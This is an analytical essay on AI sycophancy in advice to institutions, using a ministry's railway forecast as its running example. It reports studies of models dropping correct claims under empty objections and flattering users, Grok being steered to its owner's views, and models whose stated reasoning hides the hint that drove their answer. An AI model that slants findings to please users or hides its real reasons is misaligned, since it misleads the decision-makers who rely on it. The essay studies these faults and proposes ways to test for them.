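Schwardmann (2026) found a different result for other kinds of decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, he gave 1,500 participants AI advice in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more arguments for whatever the user already leaned towards. But on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts he surveyed had not expected. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants did not prefer the more sycophantic versions.

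Perhaps people want support when they describe a quarrel and information when they have a problem to solve. The minister's rail line is a bit of both, since the question is about passengers and costs but the minister's reputation depends on the answer. Schwardmann's results suggest that an advisor with a mild bias towards agreement can still improve decisions, because its answers contain information the user lacked.

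### What happens when a user objects?

An official who dislikes a forecast may just say it is wrong. A study led from the University of Edinburgh, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), tested how 14 models respond to such objections. The researchers asked each model 210 questions about subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, then objected to its answers without offering new evidence. The objections ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false".

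In 85% of the 32,340 replies, the models validated the user by apologising, offering praise or expressing agreement. They openly resisted in only 2%. Yet they kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Even among replies with an explicit apology, 59% kept the claim.

About 96% of the models' original answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that abandoned one was usually making a mistake. The researchers could not check the advice this way because there was no single correct answer.

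GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%. More capable models were not reliably firmer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers counted as a frontier model, kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than average, while a small Qwen model kept them at least 25 points more often.

The type of objection mattered too. When the user warned that the advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. A ministry that tested its advisor with only one kind of objection could badly misjudge how it would respond to another.

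When users challenged advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 28% of replies, compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. The share was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice. It is often right to send a patient to a doctor. But if the ministry's advisor responded to an objection by suggesting that the minister consult the project's own planners, it would be sending the minister to the people whose judgement its forecast contradicted, even though the forecast had not changed.

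Each test in the study stopped after a single objection, but a determined official can keep objecting for an hour. The questions and objections were also artificial, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what an institution should measure than for predicting how its current model will behave.

### Changing the tone or changing the finding

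Suppose the advisor forecasts a 34% chance that the line will fail, and the ministry will pause construction if the risk is above 20%. An official objects to the forecast without giving a reason. The advisor might apologise, acknowledge how much the line means to the region and repeat the 34%, which would change only its tone. But if it lowered the forecast to 15% because the official was displeased, it would change its finding, and the ministry would no longer pause construction.

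An institution that measured only tone could choose the worse advisor. Suppose officials object, without evidence, to 100 well-founded forecasts from each of two models. One model apologises 80 times and changes five forecasts. The other apologises ten times and changes 30. The first sounds more like a flatterer, but the second abandons six times as many well-founded forecasts.

In the Edinburgh study, the models' tone was only weakly related to whether they kept their claims. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately in one experiment. Taking people's side had a large effect on how right they felt, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect compared with a neutral one. An institution therefore need not insist on a cold advisor, which may still tell it what it wants to hear.

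An apologetic tone can also mislead an official into assuming that the advisor has withdrawn its forecast, and reporting this to the minister. Alnasser and colleagues worry instead that users will take an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered.

Developers may also find it hard to change a model's tone in training without changing its conclusions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in *Nature*, whose title reports that training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". Developers who adjust a model's tone should therefore recheck its conclusions.

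Softened claims are the hardest to classify. If "the line will fail" becomes "the line faces significant challenges", the advisor may have changed its forecast or only stated it more politely. The two human experts in the Edinburgh study agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of the replies, and much of their disagreement was about how far it had changed. Asking the advisor for a probability before and after the objection removes most of this difficulty. If the advisor replaces its number with a phrase about challenges, the ministry should treat that as a changed finding, because the ministry can no longer compare the forecast with its threshold.

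A model that never changes its forecast would get a perfect score on a test made up only of empty objections, but it would be useless to an official with a new passenger count. As the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* states, training a model to resist its users can make it worse at responding to good reasons. Besides any measure of tone, the ministry therefore needs to know how far the forecast moves after an empty objection, which should be hardly at all, and how far it moves after real evidence.

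### Is sycophancy becoming less common?

Studies disagree about whether language models are becoming more sycophantic. Schwardmann found in July 2026 that leading models were not. But Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") describes a Stanford study in which sycophancy was one of three documented weaknesses that got worse. Nearly half of the weaknesses that researchers had documented disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them.

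Anthropic says sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, though it also mentions "wet blanket" responses, which sound like the opposite fault. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it doesn't show how the model compares with competitors'.

Comparable figures for the models released in autumn 2026 are hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. Even-handedness is related to sycophancy but different, since a model could treat left and right alike and still give in to any user who complained. In November, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established scientific facts.

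Some models have probably improved on some measures, but there is no good evidence that the problem is shrinking across the industry. The studies measure different things, such as how often a model praises a user's behaviour or abandons a correct answer, so a model could improve on one while getting worse on another.

A ministry that hasn't tested its own version for sycophancy should be more cautious about the model's good news than its bad news. A warning from the flattering advisor in the earlier example raised the estimated risk from 10% to 74%, but a reassurance from the same advisor would lower it only to about 5%. The planners would probably treat that reassurance as proof that they were right.

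## Does pressure from institutions push developers towards agreeable models?

Developers train models mainly on the preferences of ordinary users and paid raters, few of whom lead institutions. But governments and companies are valuable customers, and they could also push developers towards agreeable models if they punish AI advisors for bad news. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

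Pressure from institutions makes models more agreeable only if several things happen in turn. First, institutions override unwelcome advice and come to value the advisor less. They then complain, switch to another supplier or change the model's instructions. Finally, the developer notices, and its next model agrees with customers more often. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

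| Step | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions override unwelcome advice | Shown | They have often done so with human experts, and people in experiments resist unwelcome advice from machines too |
| They value the advisor less | Shown for individuals, plausible for institutions | People trust sources more when the sources agree with them |
| They complain, switch or change the instructions | Plausible | Consumers and one company's owner have complained, but institutions seldom publish such decisions |
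| The developer notices | Shown for public complaints, untested for overrides | Most overrides happen in private |
| The next model agrees more | Plausible | One developer changed its chatbot's answers after its owner objected, but no customer's override is known to have had this effect |

Nobody seems to have followed all five steps in a single case, from a rejected forecast to a more obliging model.

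### Why employees report what the boss already thinks

Economists studied this problem long before AI advisors existed. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that employees have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the supervisor judges their work subjectively. Robin Hanson's *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, restates the model in simple terms.

Suppose a boss pays an employee to estimate how many passengers a railway will carry. The boss can't see how carefully the employee works, and nobody will learn the true number. The only check is the boss's own rough estimate, so the boss pays more for a report close to it.

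This works well if the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. An employee who finds that 4 million people a year will use the line should expect the boss's estimate to be near 4 million too, because both are estimates of the same number, so the best choice is to report the finding honestly. But if the employee hears that the boss expects 8 million, answering 8 million pays best, whatever the study found. The employee then earns more by finding out what the boss thinks than by counting passengers.

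Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that their employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get employees both to work hard and to report honestly. So yes-men aren't inevitable even in theory, and a buyer who gets them may have chosen a bad way to reward advice.

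Hanson objects that a boss in this model should hide any opinion until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Perhaps they want to show dominance, or their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. An AI advisor can also learn the transport minister's opinion by reading the announcement of the route.

An AI advisor doesn't need a bonus to work hard, so a boss's original reason for rewarding an employee's agreement doesn't apply. But the developer wants its contract renewed. If the ministry bases renewal on whether officials found the advisor's answers sensible, the developer has an incentive to make the advisor agree with them, just as the employee has an incentive to agree with the boss.

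The power to reject advice can also distort it directly. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who may choose none of them. The adviser wants the best project but doesn't share the decision-maker's interest in doing nothing. To avoid a refusal, the adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the decision-maker, even though another would be better for both of them. A model doesn't inherently have this motive, but training that rewarded it whenever users accepted its recommendations could produce the same behaviour.

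Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that an adviser can look talented by defying an instruction when only the adviser knows how good their information is. A developer might similarly sell a blunt model to customers who think bluntness is a sign of intelligence. That would not be much of an improvement, since a model that disagrees to seem intelligent is no more accurate than one that flatters.

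### Why agreement looks like accuracy

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that suppliers can have a reason to slant their reports even if their customers want only the truth. Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper is careless, much as the ministry's trust in its advisor fell after an unexpected warning. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy may therefore hold back the story, even if its editors believe it.

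The same reasoning applies to railways. Suppose planners know that 100 of every 1,000 lines will fail, but not which ones. A few AI advisors are perfect and the rest are right 95% of the time, but customers can't tell them apart. A perfect advisor would warn about 100 lines. An ordinary one that reported honestly would warn about 140, of which 95 will fail and 45 are sound.

Ordinary advisors issue more warnings than better ones, so each warning makes an advisor look ordinary. A developer can improve its advisor's reputation by making it withhold some warnings. This stops helping once the total number of warnings falls to 100, because institutions can then infer nothing about the advisor's quality from a warning.

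| | Honest advisor | Advisor that protects its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about lines that will fail | 95 | 68 |
| Warnings about sound lines | 45 | 32 |
| All warnings | 140 | 100 |

The advisor can't distinguish its mistaken warnings from its correct ones, so it withholds some of both. The ministry hears about only 68 of the 100 failing lines instead of 95. Yet overall accuracy drops only from 95% to about 94%, so a ministry that looked at that figure could easily miss the change.

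In general, if θ is the customer's confidence in the expected outcome and π is the ordinary advisor's accuracy, the share of contrary findings it withholds is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

With θ at 0.9 and π at 0.95, the share is 29%. It would be about 6% if the planners were only 70% confident that a line would succeed, and zero if they had no leaning. It also approaches zero as the advisor approaches perfect accuracy. The formula holds only when the advisor's accuracy is higher than the customer's confidence, and it describes the most informative of several possible outcomes, so the slant could be worse.

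The result depends above all on the customer never learning the truth. An advisor caught giving false reassurance loses its reputation, so slanting becomes risky when outcomes appear quickly. In the railway example, suppose that perfect advisors are rare, the developer's future income is proportional to the advisor's reputation, and the ordinary advisor starts from the same 10% failure rate as the planners. Slanting then stops being profitable once there is about a 47% chance that the truth will come out before the ministry judges the advisor. That chance is close to 100% for a forecast of next month's passenger numbers, but close to zero for a line that opens in ten years if the contract comes up for renewal in two years.

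Gentzkow and Shapiro find some support for this in the news business. Weather forecasts show relatively little bias, and local sports columnists, whose readers learn the score within days, don't excessively favour the home team when they predict results.

Competition can help as well, since a rival may expose a slanted report. But this works only if the rivals have different owners, and it may not work at all if customers enjoy having their views confirmed. Gentzkow and Shapiro contrast their model with one by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, in which customers do enjoy this and competition ties reports more closely to what customers already believe. Ministers probably want the truth and also like being told they are right, so it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

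Surveys support the idea that people rate sources they agree with as more accurate. In one survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of American conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. The Dutch police officers in the earlier experiment also trusted an AI system more when it agreed with their intuition.

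Suppliers do respond to this kind of pressure. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), a study of American daily newspapers, found that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in political slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. Most of the variation had other causes, but this is good evidence that a business can learn its customers' opinions and follow them without anyone ordering it to.

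Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can adapt to each user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the November midterms, with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers differed mostly in what they emphasised.

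These results are preliminary, and two AI models judged the slant. If the results hold up, an official who has spent months using the same account to draft speeches about the rail line might get slightly more favorable answers about it, even without having overridden anything. The effect is small enough that it would rarely change a decision.

### Grok and its owner

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, offers a chatbot called Grok on Musk's social network X. In the summer of 2025 Musk publicly objected to several of its answers, and xAI changed the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation, known as its system prompt.

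When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk had long worried about falling birth rates.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to answer. In June it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect"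 answers, and under that prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times report quoted by FlowingData (2025). The instructions also had effects that xAI seems not to have wanted. In early July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction for about a week.

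Musk and his supporters saw the changes as corrections to a model that was too "woke", and xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". xAI also explained why its new model, Grok 4, searched for Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. When users asked Grok what it thought, the company said, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and instead looked up what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and told Grok to rely on its own analysis. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

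If xAI's explanation is right, Grok inferred whose opinions mattered from information about who had built it, and nobody told it to adopt its owner's opinions. An advisor with information that it works for the transport ministry could similarly look up the minister's speeches, even if nobody told it to flatter.

The episode shows that a developer can respond to a complaint within days and that a few sentences of instructions can change a model's conclusions. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because Musk owned xAI and was not a customer. xAI also offered businesses a version without these instructions. That version answered the same questions about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini, so business customers were apparently not the ones asking for a slant.

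Grok has since shown a strong political leaning in at least one kind of test. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American election races and told them not to hedge. *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that when the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?") (林, 2026) adds that each model refused to choose more than 300 times out of 1,437.

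Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans and OpenAI chooses Democrats") that OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and required a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT refuses the same question. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not comment in time for the article.

Convovo's question did not indicate the user's politics, so neither model was tailoring its answers to the user's views. The models' leanings could come from their owners, customers, training text or the websites they searched. When the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts that suppliers will lean in opposite directions when their customers disagree, but owners, training text or search results could produce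 the same pattern.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, on 13 February. It explained that some users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. TechRadar reported that OpenAI believed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since dealt with most of these concerns, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time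 OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, found that users wanted GPT-4o back for a range of reasons, not only because it flattered them. Some had built their work around it and lost it without notice, which one called "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 10% of the discussion concerned users' rights and AI governance. Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy and found that they had not.

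An official who complains that a new advisor is worse than the old one may have a good reason, a bad one or a mistaken one, and a developer that only counts complaints can't tell which.

The protests led OpenAI to bring the model back within a day, and the company considered the same concerns when it judged whether later models were good enough to replace it. As far as its statements show, it mainly changed tone, though training a model to change its tone can also affect its conclusions. But OpenAI retired a popular model against its most devoted users' wishes, so a developer can notice pressure and still resist it.

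These users complained in public. Officials who set aside a forecast in a closed meeting give the developer no such signal, and business contracts often bar developers from training on customers' conversations. The developer may learn only that a ministry did not renew its contract, and the reason could be the price. This lack of feedback is probably the weakest point in the argument that overrides make models agreeable.

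### When a government sets the terms

A government can avoid this problem by writing its preferences into its purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a "dogma" that models should not favour. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and obtain a way for users to report answers that broke them.

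The order is partly reasonable. It cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which was an error, and an institution is entitled to demand truthful answers. But neutrality is hard to define when the truth is in dispute. An agency can then judge an answer only against its own opinion, as Prendergast's boss does, and the developer risks losing a contract. If officials report only the answers they dislike, the rule will correct errors in only one direction.

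The order is about political values more than forecasts, and a developer could comply by making its model more careful. An agency dropping a model over an accurate but unwelcome finding would be clear evidence of harm. The US government's dispute with Anthropic was not about a finding, and Grok's troubles in 2025 did not end xAI's work for the government. In a June 2026 filing quoted by Techdirt's Bode and Masnick, the Justice Department defended the power supply of an xAI data centre because it supports military operations.

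The same government also tests the safety of new AI models, through the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

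On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, citing two former officials who asked not to be named (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). According to the article, the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which it may need because its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

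Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. But a government that buys models, decides whether they are neutral and supervises the testers has several ways to press its views on developers, who can work out which answers would be safest even if it never explicitly threatens them.

### When the developer dislikes the answer

A developer may have its own reasons to discourage a conclusion, even if no customer objects to it. The clearest case is advice about AI itself. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted advisors could help governments avoid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, if such an explosion really is dangerous. Every government would hear the same warning from an advisor it trusted and would know that the others had heard it too.

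Goldhaber sees several ways this could fail. One is that many of the companies building the advisors have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophe. A developer could do this in preference training by rating answers higher when they treat such concerns as exaggerated. If a government then asked the model whether to limit AI development, it would be like a transport ministry asking its rail contractor whether to build the line.

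Competition might not expose this bias, because rival developers could all lose money from the same limit. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that adding news outlets can leave bias unchanged if they all have the same owner, and a financial interest shared by developers could have a similar effect.

This interest varies somewhat between companies. A company with smaller models might profit from a limit on the largest ones. Leading developers also publish warnings about their own technology, and a sceptic could suspect them of exaggerating its dangers to make it sound powerful. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, and there is no public evidence that any developer has trained a model not to give such warnings.

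Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raises a different doubt. AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill, so they can become superhuman where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and programming, but lag behind in philosophy and long-term strategy. An advisor might give poor advice about the future of AI even if its developer were completely honest.

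The two problems make each other harder to detect. If a model reassures a government that rapid AI development is safe, the cause could be its developer's interest, its own bad judgement or the fact that development is safe. With little feedback, the government can't easily tell which. Developers also have the most incentive to slant answers on these questions, because few outcomes arrive in time to expose the slant.

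### What pushes developers towards accuracy

Customers who measure results don't want a model that flatters them. A trader who loses money on an AI's forecasts will stop paying for them, and programmers soon find out whether code works. Musk spent part of 2025 correcting Grok's opinions. But in October 2026 he said that a new product, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models, and that it would choose "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026).

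Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that markets solve the problem of yes-men for private firms. Firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas governments face little or no such penalty. Block is too optimistic about firms, since a bad strategy can take years to fail, but he identifies a real weakness of ministries. Market discipline also falls on the buyer of the advice rather than the seller, so a developer that sells comforting forecasts to a ministry can prosper for as long as the ministry does not check them.

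Legal pressure on developers mostly concerns harm to individual users. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their relatives' delusions or suicidal thoughts. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google and other developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The lawsuits and the letter give developers a strong reason to reduce flattery of vulnerable people, and some of the improvement may carry over to official advice. But a ministry that lost billions on a railway would find it hard to blame the developer, because its own officials made the decision and the contract probably makes the ministry responsible for it.

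Published tests let customers compare models on measures that no single customer could afford to run. Convovo released every answer it collected, and outsiders can repeat the test on the next version of a model. But a developer can prepare for a public test, and most tests of sycophancy use questions with known answers, where developers already had the least reason to slant their models.

Outside assessors with access to a company's internal work could examine how a model came to agree. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors publish independently, though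 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

With enough access, an assessor could compare a model's forecasts before and after preference training, or look for rewards that favour reassuring answers about AI. No ministry can do this from outside. The arrangements are only weeks old, and assessors will also have to examine much graver dangers than a bias in railway forecasts.

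### How strong is the case?

The case for the full chain is weak, although most of its parts are believable. If the five steps were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about 17%. Hundreds of millions of ordinary users, who rate, keep or abandon these products, also put much more pressure on developers to please than institutions do. Models would probably flatter ministers to some degree even if no ministry had ever overridden a model's advice.

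Institutional pressure is most likely to matter for forecasts that take many years to check, because accuracy scores and lawsuits do little to discourage slanting there. Researchers could test this by giving successive versions of a model the same old planning files, once with the sponsor's hopes included and once without. If institutional pressure is shaping the models, later versions should shift further towards the sponsor's view on a line's profits in 2040, but not on next month's passenger numbers. Ordinary users' preferences could produce some of the same shift, so researchers would also need to compare models sold mainly to governments with models sold mainly to consumers.

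A ministry can also get an agreeable model without influencing the developer, because many customers can write standing instructions for their own copy of a model, as xAI wrote them for Grok. Officials who tell their advisor to "support the department's agreed priorities" could make it agreeable the same day, while the developer still sells an honest model to everyone else.

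## How can an institution check a conclusion it does not want to accept?

A forecast can be wrong because of an outdated figure, a bad assumption, the wording of the question or the model's poor judgement. No single check finds all of these. Some checks take an afternoon, while others take weeks and need outside help, so it makes sense for the ministry to begin with the quick ones.

### Look up the facts

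Suppose the advisor puts the chance that the line will fail at 60%, while the ministry, after weighing that warning against its planners' view, puts it at 34%. Officials can list the facts behind the advisor's forecast and look up the source for each. They need to know whether the source exists, contains the figure the advisor took from it, and is still the latest version.

The advisor may have used a population forecast from 2021, and the statistics office has since published a higher one. The officials should rerun the advisor's forecast with the new figure before they argue about it. If the 60% falls to 57%, correcting the mistake gives them almost no reason to build. If it falls to 15%, most of the case against the line depended on the old figure.

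This check can't find facts that the advisor left out, and the advisor can give correct facts the wrong weight in a forecast. Officials should also look just as hard for mistakes that made the line seem better than it is, such as a construction budget that staff know is out of date.

### Be careful with the explanation

Officials will also read the advisor's reasons, and may feel they have checked the forecast once the reasons make sense to them. An experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, suggests this feeling is unreliable.

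In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 real entries to a global health contest. They made some decisions without AI, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and its written reasons. When the model recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of opinion, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. On matters of fact, the reasons made no significant difference.

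A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and also assesses their quality. People made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. Adding reasons made people comply more but did not improve their decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version of the paper, in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons led people to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. The experiment used the panel's opinion as its standard of quality, so it does not show which ventures would have succeeded.

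According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Ruth Cohen and three colleagues found in another experiment that people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. In August 2026 they revised the paper to make a weaker claim. The differences between the four kinds of help they had tested fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

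Explanations probably help when they are easier to check than the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* points out that on hard tasks, the explanations in earlier experiments were often as difficult to follow as the task itself. A list of five comparable rail lines with their passenger numbers is easier to check than an essay on the future of rail travel. People may also read the explanation instead of checking the conclusion. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, but didn't change how often they accepted the advice.

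The stated reasons may also not be what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into the question. Models frequently based their answer on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The review also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model probably can't do a long cost calculation without writing out the steps, so those steps are likely to affect the answer. But it may not need any written steps to form an overall impression that a railway will fail.

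Officials can test whether the advisor's stated reasons drove its conclusion, even if they can't see inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies it should. If the decisive reason given for a pessimistic forecast is slow population growth, the ministry can give the advisor the same file with fast growth. If the forecast hardly changes, something else was driving it. The ministry can also delete the minister's speeches from the file. If the forecast then changes, the speeches influenced it, even if the stated reasons never mentioned them.

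A forecast can be right even when the reasons given for it are not the real ones, just as a doctor with an excellent record may be poor at explaining a diagnosis. But officials shouldn't treat those reasons as separate evidence, and refuting one of them may not make the forecast any less reliable.

### Find the part in dispute

The prediction that the line will fail combines several forecasts, and the planners may disagree with only one of them. They can find which one by setting out their own calculation and the advisor's in the same form.

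| | Planners | Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys a year | 8 million | 5 million |
| Income at $25 a journey | $200 million | $125 million |
| Yearly costs, including loan repayments | $170 million | $180 million |
| Result | $30 million surplus | $55 million loss |

Next they swap one estimate at a time. The line makes $20 million a year with the planners' passenger numbers and the advisor's costs, but loses $45 million with the advisor's passenger numbers and the planners' costs. The disagreement is therefore mainly about passenger numbers, and an expensive new study of construction costs would not settle it. With the advisor's costs, the line would still break even at 7.2 million journeys.

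The planners can split the passenger figure again. Perhaps they assumed that developers would build 60,000 homes near the stations by 2040, while the advisor assumed 20,000. The housing department may know how many of those homes have planning permission. The disagreement is then about how many homes will be built, and someone can assess that without deciding whether to trust the AI.

Splitting a conclusion into parts can mislead people when several things all have to go right. If the business case rests on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. Planners could check each assumption, find it reasonable, and wrongly conclude that the plan is safe.

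### Ask again in different words

An official who asks "We expect the line to cover its costs; do you agree?" shows the model which answer they expect. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much such wording matters. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements for or against the claim, from plain assertions to "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

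Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for it. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, and "I believe" produced more of it than "the user believes". Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic, and having a separate model do the rewriting reduced it further.

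The result is less dramatic than it looks, because a question that states no opinion gives a model nothing to agree with. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether asking neutrally makes a model more accurate.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) fills part of this gap by using factual questions with known answers and phrasing correct and incorrect opinions in 21 ways. Models followed an opinion most readily when the user presented it as shared with them, as in "we think", and least readily when the user attributed it to another AI. Officials often write "we think" because they speak for a ministry.

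The ministry should therefore ask a neutral question, such as what the probability is that the line's income will cover its costs in 2040. It should then ask the same question twice more, once saying that it expects success and once saying that it expects failure. Comparing the answers shows how much the wording affects them. Suppose the advisor puts the chance of failure at 60% when asked neutrally, 45% when the ministry says it expects success and 75% when it says it expects failure. This advisor is clearly too easy to influence, but all three answers are above the 20% at which the ministry should pause, so the wording doesn't affect the decision. It would if the threshold were 50%, because the 45% answer would fall below it.

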